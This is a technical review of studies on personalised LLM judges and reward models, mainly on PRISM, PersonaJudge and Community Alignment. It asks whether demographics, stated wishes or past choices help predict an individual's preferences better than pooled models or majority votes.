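Chen and colleagues measured the value of the same fields much more precisely, using statistical models instead of an LLM judge. They started with a pooled model that predicts a response's score from its text, which LLM wrote it and its position on the screen. This model ordered 65.8% of opening-turn pairs correctly for people who were not in its training data. They then added one kind of personal information at a time and tested on 1,307 participants.

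Chen and colleagues found that adding users' demographics and experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 points (95% interval −0.85 to −0.26). Adding the survey's importance ratings changed accuracy by between −0.23 and +0.02 points, depending on how they were included. Adding the similarity between a response and the user's own written wishes raised it by 0.06 points (interval −0.01 to 0.13). A better pooled model with no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points, more than any kind of personal information they tried.

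A model that learns dozens of weak links between groups and text features will pick up some accidental ones, which make it less accurate on new people. This could explain why accuracy fell with demographics, even if demographics are not misleading. A prompted judge avoids this problem because it is not fitted to PRISM, though it may introduce stereotypes.

The near-zero result for written wishes is weaker evidence about LLM judges, because the statistical model could only measure how similar the text of the wishes was to the text of the response. If a user writes "don't lecture me", a response about lecturing would count as similar even if it lectured them. A language model can read the instruction and check whether a response follows it, so the 1.8 points that o3 gained from wishes are compatible with the 0.06 points here. In both experiments, stated wishes helped more than demographics,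 but neither helped much.

### Why the profile reveals so little about one choice

Dong and colleagues call the basic problem persona sparsity: the facts in the profile have no bearing on the question at hand. Their results on other datasets fit this explanation. On OpinionQA, which is built from American opinion surveys, the profile includes the respondent's party and ideology, and it raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.5%. That is a larger gain than on PRISM, on questions where those facts plainly matter. (The doubt about which model produced the no-profile figures applies here too.)

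They also tested whether a better reader could predict more from the same profiles. For each of 300 OpinionQA questions, three crowd workers read the respondent's profile and predicted the answer. The workers' majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 59.6% for the workers individually. This suggests that the profile is the main limit on accuracy, at least for a judge as capable as GPT-4, although the workers weren't experts and had little reason to try hard.

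Even a relevant fact about a user describes a group whose members disagree. In one example from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), a study of 23 open-weight models, four women rated how offensive they found a Reddit comment about men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Two chose "not offensive at all", one the midpoint and one "very offensive". When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which was the most common answer among the four but wrong for half of them.

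Across that study's three tasks, which concern politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, demographic profiles had little average effect on how closely instruction-tuned models' ratings matched those of the groups described. But the models moved towards the judgments of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The study compared ratings of single texts with those of whole groups, so its results do not translate into pairwise accuracy. They still show that a judge with a gain near zero may have used the profile and been wrong about as often as it was right, rather than ignored it. Occhipinti and colleagues also cite earlier findings that demographics predict a person's ratings less well than that person's values or past ratings do.

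Stated priorities avoid the problem of group averages because they come from the user, but they are abstract. Chen and colleagues compared what PRISM participants called important with what they later scored highly. The strongest influence they found was length, which the survey never mentioned. A response one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusals or disclaimers took off 2.1.

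They then tested whether people who care more about an attribute reward it more. They found no such effect with simple text measures, such as counting numbers and names to represent factuality. The average extra weight was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08. But most of these measures barely tracked what participants themselves perceived as factual or helpful. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response, they found a link. People who placed creativity above other qualities favoured models that others found creative.

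So people's stated priorities carry some information about their preferences, and a language model that recognises creativity better than a word count does might be able to use it. But the effect is small. A priority one standard deviation higher goes with 0.93 points of extra weight on the matching quality, while the best and worst responses in a typical opening turn are 52 points apart. A difference of about a point will seldom change which response ranks first.

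Pairwise accuracy can understate what a profile adds, because it improves only when the profile corrects a wrong prediction. Learning that a user likes long answers more than most people do changes the expected size of their preference, but the judge would have picked the longer answer anyway. In Chen and colleagues' results, for example, combining stated priorities with the perceived strengths of each model slightly improved the prediction of scores but left the ordering of responses unchanged.

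Their estimates for length show that most people prefer longer responses, but to different degrees. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight on length is 0.23, and the standard deviation between people is 0.17. If these weights follow a normal distribution, only about one person in eleven prefers shorter responses when all else is equal.

A person's preferences also change between conversations. Participants favored longer responses more strongly when their own prompt was long and when the topic was controversial. For most of the text features that Chen and colleagues studied, the weight a person gave a feature varied at least as much from one conversation to the next as it did between people. A profile written before the first conversation cannot capture these changes within a person.

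### Whether a better profile would help

More concrete statements seem to predict more. In their feedback after conversations, some PRISM participants asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter ones rewarded length less in their other conversations, even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. Extrapolating from their estimate suggests that someone who asked for brevity every time would be roughly indifferent to length. The relative priorities from the survey did not detectably predict how much participants rewarded length.

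Few users make such requests, however. The coding rules found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, though they miss most indirect requests. Adding this feedback raised pairwise accuracy by 0.13 points over the pooled model, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.24. No other personal information had an interval entirely above zero, but with twelve comparisons and no correction for multiple comparisons, one such result could be luck. Asking every user about length and formatting on a form would avoid relying on these requests, but nobody in PRISM filled in such a form, so we don't know how much it would help predict their choices.

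Simply making the profile longer is less promising. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned returning participants to talk to a model whose prompt held either their demographics or a fuller description, which GPT-4o had summarised from their demographics, stated wishes, and old conversations and choices. The difference in how participants rated the two was minimal. The model had to write for the user instead of judging on their behalf, and it might have understood the description without managing to act on it. Still, the ratings came from the users themselves.

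None of these experiments gave a judge a long interview or a life story, which could contain specific opinions that a two-sentence self-description leaves out. The most recent judge to receive a written profile of a PRISM user was the April 2025 version of o3, and current models may make better use of free text. There is less reason to expect them to make better use of demographics, because the gain from demographics was no larger at 70B parameters than at 3B.

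## What the user's past choices add

An earlier choice between responses shows what a user preferred, so it should help a judge more than the user's age or general values do. The tester can put such choices in the prompt as examples, have a language model condense them into a short description of the user (an inferred persona), or train the judge on many users' histories so that it learns how earlier choices predict later ones. On filtered PRISM, examples and personas usually raise accuracy by less than 4 points. Training leads to much higher accuracy, but only part of that increase comes from information about the user.

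### Examples and personas in SynthesizeMe

SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues propose, produces both a persona and a set of examples:

1. A model goes through some of the user's earlier pairs, guesses each choice and gives a reason, knowing nothing about the user. It discards the reasons behind wrong guesses. After ten such trials, it keeps the batch of reasons that best predicts a few held-back choices.
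2. From that batch, the model writes a persona.
3. With the persona in its prompt, the model repeats the guessing and keeps the batch of examples that best predicts the held-back choices.

The judge can then receive the persona, the examples or both. To test examples alone, Ryan and colleagues ran only the third step.

| What the judge received | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 52.8% | 54.4% |
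| Inferred persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 53.3% | 57.0% |

Examples raised the 70B judge's accuracy by 3.4 points. If two versions of the judge differ in correctness on a quarter of the 3,033 test pairs, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about ±2 points, with a modest allowance for clustering. The gain from examples is therefore probably real, while the persona's effects, −0.5 points alone and −0.8 when added to the examples, are indistinguishable from zero. Ryan and colleagues also gave the 70B judge another kind of prose summary, a running list of insights about the user modelled on ChatGPT's memory. With that list the judge scored 54.2%, no better than with the persona.

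One likely cause is the quality of the reasons. A model that guesses right about 54% of the time will often be right for the wrong reason, and those reasons go into the persona. The held-back choices are a weak check, because a user with the median 22 pairs has only about four of them. If every batch of reasons gave 54% accuracy, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one of ten independent batches got all four right, so the winning batch may have been selected by luck. Examples are less affected because, although most also include the model's reasons, the recorded choice is correct even when the reason is wrong.

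The instructions for writing the persona also matter. When the 8B model used instructions that Ryan and colleagues had optimised with a 70B model, it reached 55.0% with the persona it wrote alone and 55.2% with that persona and examples.

### A second test favours personas

*EpiPersona* reports the opposite pattern on the same test pairs with the same 70B judge. The judge scored 55.9% without user information and between 57.8% and 58.4% with personas that five different language models had summarised from users' histories. With one, three or five past examples, retrieved for their similarity to the current conversation, it scored between 55.8% and 56.4%.

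The two tests used different kinds of examples, which may explain the disagreement. The retrieved examples came without reasons, numbered at most five, and did not have to predict any held-back choices. Ryan and colleagues' judge had access to about eleven examples for the median user. The benefit of personas also depended on the judge. The same personas added only 0.5 to 1.2 points when GPT-OSS-120B replaced Llama.

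So prose personas can be useful despite the SynthesizeMe results. In each test, the better format added roughly 2 to 3.5 points for Llama 70B, and a tester has to try both to find out which suits a given judge. Which model writes the persona seems to matter less. In *EpiPersona*, personas by Llama 3.1 8B worked as well as those by Qwen3-235B, and Ryan and colleagues found that a weak model's SynthesizeMe prompts could help a stronger judge.

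Changing the style of a profile may have little effect on a judge's answers. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) had a language model label preferences on PRISM with two styles of profile, and 87.2% of the labels were the same with both. Switching styles could therefore have raised accuracy by at most 12.8 points, and in practice the gain would be smaller because some labels will change from right to wrong.

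### Results across model families

Ryan and colleagues also gave SynthesizeMe prompts to seven models from other families.

| Judge | PRISM, no user information | PRISM, SynthesizeMe | Arena, no user information | Arena, SynthesizeMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.1% | 56.0% | 61.4% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.3% | 57.4% | 60.7% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.2% | 56.7% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1% | 58.9% | 59.9% | 61.8% |
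| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.0% | 57.8% | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.7% | 58.4% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5% | 57.8% | 68.1% | 66.4% |

All seven judges gained on PRISM, which is stronger evidence than any single result because most of the gains are too small to be convincing alone. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, 2.8 points, but its gain and that of Llama 3.3 70B are probably inflated because both models helped select the pairs in filtered PRISM. The six judges in the table other than GPT-4o-mini gained 1.0 point on average, which may better predict what a new judge would gain. Selection cannot fully explain the gains, because Llama 3.1 8B did not help select the pairs and still gained 2.4 points with its best SynthesizeMe prompt.

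Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.8-point loss on Chatbot Arena is weak evidence that history can mislead a strong judge, because the test set has only 284 pairs and the loss amounts to about five of them in a single run. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained the Gemini 2.5 models on the public Arena data, which would have inflated the unconditioned judge's 68.1%.

### From a persona to scoring criteria

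P-GenRM, the judge that Zhang and colleagues built, writes a new persona for each question, whereas a SynthesizeMe persona stays the same. It reads the user's history, infers a persona for the current situation, and derives criteria with weights that add up to 100. It then scores each response from 1 to 10 on every criterion and picks the response with the higher weighted total. In one published example, a PRISM user asks for music recommendations, and helpful, specific suggestions are worth 30 points and factual accuracy 20. When the same user asks whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, the criteria include philosophical engagement, worth 15 points.

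Zhang and colleagues first tried this sequence as a prompt, without further training the models. On filtered PRISM, it raised o3's accuracy from 56.3% to 63.9%, a far larger gain than SynthesizeMe achieved with any model. But unlike SynthesizeMe, the prompt also includes the user's stated wishes for an AI and the ratings in which they explained their earlier choices.

| Method | User information | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | o3 |
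|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned | None | 52.0% | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Past choices in the prompt | History | 56.2% | 57.1% | not reported |
| SynthesizeMe | History | 54.7% | 58.2% | 58.5% |
| Persona, then criteria | History, stated wishes, ratings | 58.3% | 61.6% | 63.9% |

The rows that use history alone show gains of 2 to 4 points, in line with the other studies. The additional gain in the last row could come from the scoring criteria or from the user's wishes and ratings. Zhang and colleagues did not test the same prompt without the wishes and ratings, which would separate the two effects.

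On Chatbot Arena, whose users filled in no survey, o3 reached 69.1% with the new prompt, only 1.4 points above SynthesizeMe, compared with 5.4 points on PRISM. This is indirect evidence that most of o3's advantage over SynthesizeMe on PRISM came from the wishes and ratings. Both Llama models show the same pattern to a lesser degree, but Qwen3-8B benefited about equally on the two datasets.

The ratings could also leak the answer, because participants gave them at the end of a conversation and the history may include turns from the test conversation.

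### What training adds

To train P-GenRM, Zhang and colleagues first had Llama 3.1 8B imitate o3's analyses, keeping only those that led to the right answer. The model's accuracy on filtered PRISM was then 57.1%. Reinforcement learning next rewarded the model for correct predictions and, with half the weight, for analyses that covered the user's explicit preferences. This raised accuracy to 63.8%, and a final stage focused on difficult pairs raised it to 65.3%. The 70B version reached 66.2%.

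These figures are 12 to 13 points above those of the untrained, unconditioned models, but not all of that difference comes from the user's history, because training also teaches the judge what PRISM participants like in general. A pooled reward model with no user information scored 63.3% in the same study.

The trained judge's input in the test is also not entirely clear. The design uses explicit preferences in training so that the finished judge can work from past choices alone, and the prompt for this stage contains only history. But some of the published sample analyses quote users' stated wishes and mention their ratings. If the test prompts also contained these, 65.3% is not a result for history alone.

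The headline figure of 68.1% requires more computation and other people's data. The 8B judge produces 16 analyses of the user, averages their scores, and adds the average score from analyses of eight other users with similar inferred preferences. The 16 analyses alone gave 66.7%, so the similar users added 1.4 points. Using 32 analyses and no similar users gave 67.6%, only 0.5 points below the headline figure.

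When P-GenRM used only the eight similar users' preferences, its accuracy fell to 57.7%, close to the result of a test with strangers' profiles. This drop may overstate how much P-GenRM depends on the individual's own choices. The pooled model's higher score suggests that an unrelated history may mislead a trained judge rather than just fail to help it. Also, if a user's history includes earlier turns of the test conversation, the judge loses those too when it switches to other users' preferences.

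He and colleagues ran a cleaner control on their own dataset, where examples and test items were separate conversations. A judge was 2.8 points more accurate on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness when shown the right person's examples than when shown someone else's. Someone else's examples would teach the judge just as much about the task, so this is the best evidence that past choices carry information about the individual.

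### How many choices a judge needs

A single past choice is of little use. In He and colleagues' study, judges with one example were slightly less accurate than the unconditioned judge. Accuracy on harmlessness rose from 44.4% with one example to 47.2% with two and 50.0% with four, but only to 50.3% with eight. Accuracy on helpfulness levelled off at 51.9%. These figures are averages that include judges given additional data about each choice, such as mouse activity or spoken reasons. Random guessing among the study's three labels would be right 33% of the time.

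For P-GenRM on Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues found a steeper rise and an earlier plateau:

| Known choices per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

Zhang and colleagues trained the judge with each number of choices, so the table reflects differences in training as well as in the information the judge had about the user. The 8-point jump between two and three choices is suspiciously large for a test on 284 pairs. They used three choices in all their experiments partly because of these results, but a tester should not treat three as a general threshold.

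SynthesizeMe improved more gradually. With Llama 70B on Chatbot Arena, its accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional choice from two to fifteen, and five choices were enough to beat the unconditioned judge. Ryan and colleagues found no comparable improvement on PRISM. They attribute this to PRISM's limit of about six conversations per user, where more pairs usually come from longer conversations on the same subjects. A judge can learn more about a person from fifteen choices on fifteen subjects than from fifteen in two conversations, especially since judges do worse when the new question is unlike those in the history.

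PRISM has too little data per user to show how much a long history helps prediction. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) compares it with a sample from Community Alignment, another preference dataset, in which the median user has 225 pairs. PRISM has about a tenth as much data per user, so a failure to find individual preferences in PRISM may simply reflect the small samples.

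### History compared with a written profile

Larger judges are clearly more accurate when given a user's past choices than when given the user's demographics. On filtered PRISM, Llama 70B was 3.9 points more accurate with SynthesizeMe's examples than with a demographic profile, and 2.9 points more accurate with Zhang and colleagues' plain list of past choices than with the profile. Only the 3B model did better with demographics, perhaps because the prompts differed.

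In Zhang and colleagues' preliminary experiment with o3, users' stated wishes helped about as much as a persona inferred from their history, though the prompt with the wishes may have included past choices too. Combining the two with the ratings helped more than any of them alone, which suggests they overlap only partly. A tester who has both past choices and stated wishes should use both and report results for each separately.

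Past choices may also help when a user's self-description is irrelevant to the question. Kirk and colleagues reproduce the self-description of one PRISM participant, a retired man aged 55 to 64, who writes about the importance of unity and teamwork. His past choices might at least show whether he prefers short answers.

A written profile is easier to collect, however. It takes one short form and is available before the first conversation. He and colleagues' annotators spent just under a minute on each judgment, so four judgments take about four minutes and a history of 15 takes nearly a quarter of an hour. A service that already asks users to compare responses collects these judgments without extra effort, but it still has none from a new user.

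Including a user's past choices also increases the compute the judge needs. Each example adds a question and two full responses to every prompt, and Zhang and colleagues identify these long prompts as the main cause of P-GenRM's running time. SynthesizeMe needs up to about 300 model calls to prepare the prompt for a median PRISM user, though only once. A persona is short, and the user can read and correct it, so it may be a better choice than examples when the two are about equally accurate.

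## The judge against the majority of other people

On filtered PRISM, giving a prompted judge the user's past choices usually raises its accuracy by less than 4 points. A reward model trained on choices pooled across users, the closest thing PRISM has to a majority vote, can be at least 9 points more accurate than the judge without the user's past choices.

### Pooled reward models on filtered PRISM

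Three studies tested a pooled model beside models that had information about the user.

| Study | Base model | Pooled model | Best personalised result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, prompted judges | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.7% | 55.0% | −6.7 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 55.2% | −9.1 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −5.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, P-GenRM with one analysis | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 65.3% | +2.0 |
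| | Llama 3.1 70B | 63.4% | 66.2% | +2.8 |
| *EpiPersona*, trained reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.6% | 60.2% | +3.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 58.5% | +1.4 |

In the tests by Ryan and colleagues, even the 3B pooled model beat every prompted judge, including GPT-4o-mini with a SynthesizeMe prompt (58.9%). In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, o3, a much stronger judge, did only about as well as a pooled model. It scored 63.9% when given the user's history, stated wishes and ratings, against 63.3% for an 8B pooled model that had no information about the user.

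Ryan and colleagues also trained pooled models with SynthesizeMe's personas and examples in the input. This directly tests whether the personas and examples add anything to what a model can learn from the population's choices. Accuracy on PRISM changed by between −1.6 and +0.5 points, within the margins of error. However, the models had limited opportunity to learn from this material, because only 25,878 of the 43,532 PRISM training entries included a SynthesizeMe prompt.

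P-GenRM is the only judge in the table that beats a pooled model trained on plenty of data. If exactly one of the two models is right on 30% of about 3,000 test pairs, the margin of error on the difference is roughly ±2 points, which makes the 8B version's lead borderline and the 70B version's a little clearer. The lead may not come from the user's history, because P-GenRM also reasons before it scores and is trained with reinforcement learning, while the pooled model only outputs a score. Training the same judge without any user history would separate these effects, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. In P-GenRM's favour, it apparently learned only from filtered data, while the pooled model had the larger unfiltered set.

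The pooled models in *EpiPersona* are 5 to 7 points less accurate than those of Ryan and colleagues, although the base models and test pairs are the same. The training data probably explains most of the gap. Ryan and colleagues used unfiltered PRISM, including the test users' earlier choices. The *EpiPersona* training split comes from filtered PRISM and shares no users with the test set. It contains only the hard pairs left after filtering, 6,369 in total, of which 4,192 serve as user history. The paper doesn't specify which of these pairs the pooled models learned from, so they had between a twentieth and a seventh as much data as Ryan and colleagues' models.

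The outcome of the comparison depends on this choice of baseline. *EpiPersona* reports results for two older personalised reward models, GPO and VPL, that match those of Ryan and colleagues to the second decimal, so they were presumably copied. Its results for the pooled model do not match. The *EpiPersona* reward model would have lost to the pooled models of Ryan and colleagues by 1.4 points at 3B and 5.8 points at 8B.

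### Personal terms on top of a shared model

Ryan and colleagues found the reverse imbalance. GPO, VPL and a third personalised model, PAL, scored 54% to 58% on filtered PRISM, well below the pooled model, but they need a history for each user and could not use all of the unfiltered data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) compares models more evenly, building each on Qwen3-0.6B and testing them all on the same split of PRISM. The pooled model scored 60.1%, VPL 59.2%, PAL 60.8% and LoRe 60.0%. Those differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The paper's own method outscored them all. It represents each user as a probability distribution, so that limited evidence about a person counts for less.

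*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* isolates the personal contribution more directly. Its model calculates the value of a response to user *u* as

score = *e* · (*p* + *d<sub>u</sub>*)

Here *e* is a numerical representation of the prompt and response, *p* is a direction that describes what everyone tends to like, and *d<sub>u</sub>* is the user's departure from it. Setting *d<sub>u</sub>* to zero turns the personalised model into a pooled one without changing anything else. On 15,754 held-out PRISM pairs from 1,029 users, a user's own direction predicted their choices no better than that of another user chosen at random.

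To check whether PRISM's small samples were to blame, the researchers planted an artificial preference in its representations and refitted the model. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find a strong personal preference with as little data as PRISM provides. It might still miss a weak preference, or one that the representations do not capture. The representations come from a general-purpose reward model, which may discard the details on which individuals differ. A language model that reads the user's history is not limited in this way.

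The same paper casts doubt on some earlier evidence for personalisation. When the researchers tried to reproduce LoRe's results, they got lower accuracies than its developers had reported. The developers told them that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected the original numbers.

### Three annotators on every item

None of these tests uses an actual vote. The PersonaJudge study by He and colleagues comes closer, because three people judged every item. It used 700 conversations for each of two tasks, drawn from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, with two candidate responses to each conversation. Annotators picked the more helpful response in one task and the more harmless one in the other, or answered "neutral". Of the 32 professional annotators, 21 worked on each task, including ten who worked on both. Each made 100 judgments per task, for a total of 4,200. Unlike PRISM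 participants, they rated responses to other people's prompts against a stated criterion, which probably leaves less room for personal taste.

The interface logged mouse movements, clicks and scrolling. Annotators later watched a replay of their session and explained each judgment aloud, which took about five minutes per item.

The judge first predicts whether the annotator would express a preference and, if so, which response they would choose. Its prompt contains one, two, four or eight of the annotator's earlier judgments, alone or with the logs, the spoken reasons or both. He et al. ran every combination with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier, for a total of 64 configurations, and tested each on 60 judgments per person and task.

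| What the judge received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Past judgments, logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Average of all 64 configurations | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Recommended setting | 58.1% | 55.8% |

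Spoken reasons helped on both tasks, while logs made the judge less accurate than past judgments alone. He and colleagues suggest that a language model can use the criteria people state in their reasons, whereas a record of clicks relates only indirectly to what they value.

The recommended setting is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight past judgments and the spoken reasons for them. It beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. Each gain is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.046 and p = 0.008). He and colleagues call this a planned comparison, but they recommend the setting partly because it scored well on these same items, so a test on new items would probably show smaller gains. After they corrected for testing 64 configurations, only three remained significant on harmlessness and none on helpfulness.

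### Where the gain comes from

Much of the average gain on harmlessness seems to come from the judges answering "neutral" more often. Annotators answered "neutral" in 43.9% of their harmlessness judgments, but the unconditioned judges did so only 1% to 2% of the time, so they were almost certain to fail with anyone who usually gave that answer.

The results for individual annotators fit this explanation. Averaged over all configurations, examples lowered accuracy on harmlessness for 11 of the 21 annotators, and two people account for all of the 2.8-point average gain. The unconditioned judges were right about these two only 12% and 21% of the time, well below chance, and examples raised this to 53% and 45%. On helpfulness, examples lowered accuracy for 10 of the 21, and the two largest individual gains again account for the entire average gain.

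The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how often the judge picks the response an annotator prefers, when the annotator has a preference. On harmlessness, the unconditioned judges were right about 79% of the time, and judges given examples about 72%, even counting only the cases where the judge also predicted a preference. On helpfulness, the figure was around 70% with or without examples. This matters for PRISM because a two-way test without ties scores only whether the judge picks the response the user prefers, so a gain from better use of "neutral" would disappear. These estimates cover all the configurations, including the weak ones with logs, and the recommended setting may do better.

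However, the control with other people's examples showed that the examples do carry some information about the individual. An annotator's own examples worked better than other people's for 15 of the 21 annotators on harmlessness and for 20 of the 21 on helpfulness. With other people's examples, accuracy was 45.0% on harmlessness, no better than with no examples, and 47.1% on helpfulness, apparently worse than with none. So a judge can learn something about a person from their examples and still gain little overall, because the examples also mislead it in other ways.

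He and colleagues regard the effect of adding examples as further evidence of personalisation. On harmlessness, the advantage of using the right person's examples grew from zero with one example to about 4 points with four or eight. On helpfulness, the advantage was already 4 points with one example and hardly changed with more.

### What a fair majority vote would score

The majority label of the three annotators matched the individual's own label 79.8% of the time on harmlessness and 76.7% on helpfulness, for items that had a majority. The judge averaged 49.0% and 52.7% on the same items. This comparison exaggerates the judge's disadvantage because the majority includes the annotator's own vote.

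The published figures are enough to estimate what the other two annotators would have predicted:

1. When the vote splits two to one, one annotator in three dissents. Annotators dissented in 20.2% of cases on harmlessness, so about 3 × 20.2 = 60.6% of the items with a majority were split and 39.4% were unanimous.
2. On a unanimous item, the other two annotators always predict the third correctly.
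3. On a split item, the other two agree with each other against the dissenter, so they are wrong about that person. For each of the remaining two annotators, the others disagree, and picking one of their labels at random is right half the time. The prediction is therefore right in a third of cases.
4. The expected accuracy is 39.4 + 60.6/3 = 59.6%.

The same calculation for helpfulness, where annotators dissented in 23.3% of cases, gives 53.4%. On the items that had a majority, two other people would have beaten the average judge by about 11 points on harmlessness and by less than 1 point on helpfulness. The recommended setting scored 58.1% and 55.8% on all items, including those where all three annotators disagreed, so it seems roughly as good as asking two other people. This result is much better for the judge than the published comparison suggests, although it relies on a setting whose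 scores may be partly due to luck. A vote of nine or ten other people would also be harder to beat than a vote of two.

### Predicting dissent

He and colleagues treat the cases where an annotator dissented as the decisive test of whether the judge has captured the individual. The judge gave the dissenter's exact label 36.7% of the time on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. Uniform guessing among three labels would be right 33.3% of the time, and a judge given no information about the annotator will sometimes match the dissenter's label too. Some accuracy is therefore possible without information about the individual, contrary to what He and colleagues argue. The unconditioned judge or a judge given someone else's examples would be a better baseline than zero, but they report no figures for either on these cases.

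Two other measures look more encouraging, but the user's profile may not explain either result. The judge departed from the majority more often when the annotator had done so, by 11.7 points on harmlessness and 14.7 on helpfulness. However, people probably dissent more on close items, where any judge is more likely to miss the majority label. When the judge did depart from the majority on a dissenter's item, it chose the dissenter's label over the one remaining alternative 61.7% and 63.2% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But the two alternatives are rarely equally plausible. If most people prefer A, a dissenter may be more likely to answer "neutral" than to prefer B, and a judge could predict that without knowing who the dissenter is.

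The judge also disagrees with the majority too often. On harmlessness, it did so in about 48% of the cases where the annotator had agreed with the majority. If the judge could overrule the majority label, it would introduce about five errors for every one it corrected on harmlessness, and about four on helpfulness. Both ratios make the judge look somewhat worse than it is, again because the majority includes the annotator's own vote.

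The average judge was 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness than always predicting each person's most frequent label, and neither result shows a significant advantage (p = 0.95 and p = 0.14). The choice of examples may be partly responsible. In the first step, He and colleagues balance the examples between "neutral" and a preference wherever they can, so the examples look much the same for someone who answers "neutral" 80% of the time as for someone who does so 20% of the time. They therefore don't show how often the person gives each label, which is the information this baseline uses. The recommended setting scored 8 to 9 points above the baseline, but He and colleagues tested only the average for significance.

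He and colleagues describe the individual signal as "genuine but modest", and they write on their conference poster that the method "complements consensus judges, doesn't replace them". The test with other people's examples is much stronger evidence that the signal is genuine than the results on dissent are. To show that the judge complements a majority vote, someone would have to combine the two and find that the combination beats the vote alone.

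### Who was hard to predict

Accuracy for individual annotators, averaged over all configurations, ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. He et al. found that two habits were associated with low accuracy.

| Habit | Correlation with accuracy, harmlessness | Correlation with accuracy, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "neutral" often | −0.27 | −0.89 |
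| Often differs from the other annotators | −0.46 | −0.68 |
| Often differs from the others, allowing for use of "neutral" | −0.58 | −0.43 |

The very strong correlation for "neutral" on helpfulness arises partly from the judge, which correctly predicted only 24.2% of neutral answers on that task, compared with 58.2% of preferences for A and 67.8% for B. Each additional neutral answer therefore lowered a person's expected score. On harmlessness, the judge correctly predicted 35.6% of neutral answers, and the correlation was much weaker. These annotators might not be unusually hard to predict for a judge that answered "neutral" as often as people do.

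The judge tends to do worst with people who often differ from others, whom a majority vote also predicts badly. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the judge in place of a majority vote, because these people have the most to gain from a personalised judge. He et al. left each annotator's own vote out of the majority, so the correlation isn't an artefact of the voting rule. With 21 annotators, the estimates are imprecise, and the correlation of −0.46 is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to about −0.75.

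Being hard to predict was not a stable trait. Among the ten people who did both tasks, the judge's accuracy for a person on one task was almost unrelated to its accuracy for them on the other (r = 0.18), although people who answered "neutral" more often on one task tended to do so on the other (r = 0.73). A judge that works for someone on one kind of question may therefore not work for them on another.

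On PRISM, a tester can look at the pairs that a pooled reward model gets wrong. If the judge gets more of those pairs right with the user's profile than without it, and doesn't lose as many on the other pairs, the profile helps where general preferences don't predict the user's choice.

### Datasets with more raters

The Community Alignment dataset would allow a much better test. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes its 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose the best of the same four responses, so a tester can predict one person's choice from the votes of at least nine others. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which leaves enough for a preference history as well. Annotators also explained their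 choice in writing for 44% of comparisons, and these explanations could serve the same purpose as the spoken reasons in PersonaJudge at a lower cost. An older dataset, DICES, also has several raters per conversation but covers only safety.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also suggest why general preferences might be so hard to beat on PRISM. They had a GPT-4o judge relabel PRISM's opening responses according to which better expressed a particular value, such as tradition or self-expression, and then used the labels to fine-tune Llama models towards that value. The fine-tuned models expressed the value more strongly than the originals only about as often as chance would predict. When they instead had one model write four deliberately different responses to each prompt, the success rate rose to around 70% to 90%. Although PRISM's responses came from 21 models, they evidently differed too little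 in the values they expressed, so even a judge that understood a user's values perfectly would have few PRISM pairs on which to use that knowledge.

Community Alignment uses deliberately varied responses to avoid this problem, but the first test of personalisation on it also found no gain. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* fitted its model to 200 annotators who wrote in English and had at least 50 pairs each. The shared direction raised accuracy from 64% to about 67%. Adding the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and the result was no better for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. For 60 new users, fitting a personal term to five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared direction alone, and fitting it to 50 choices brought no improvement.

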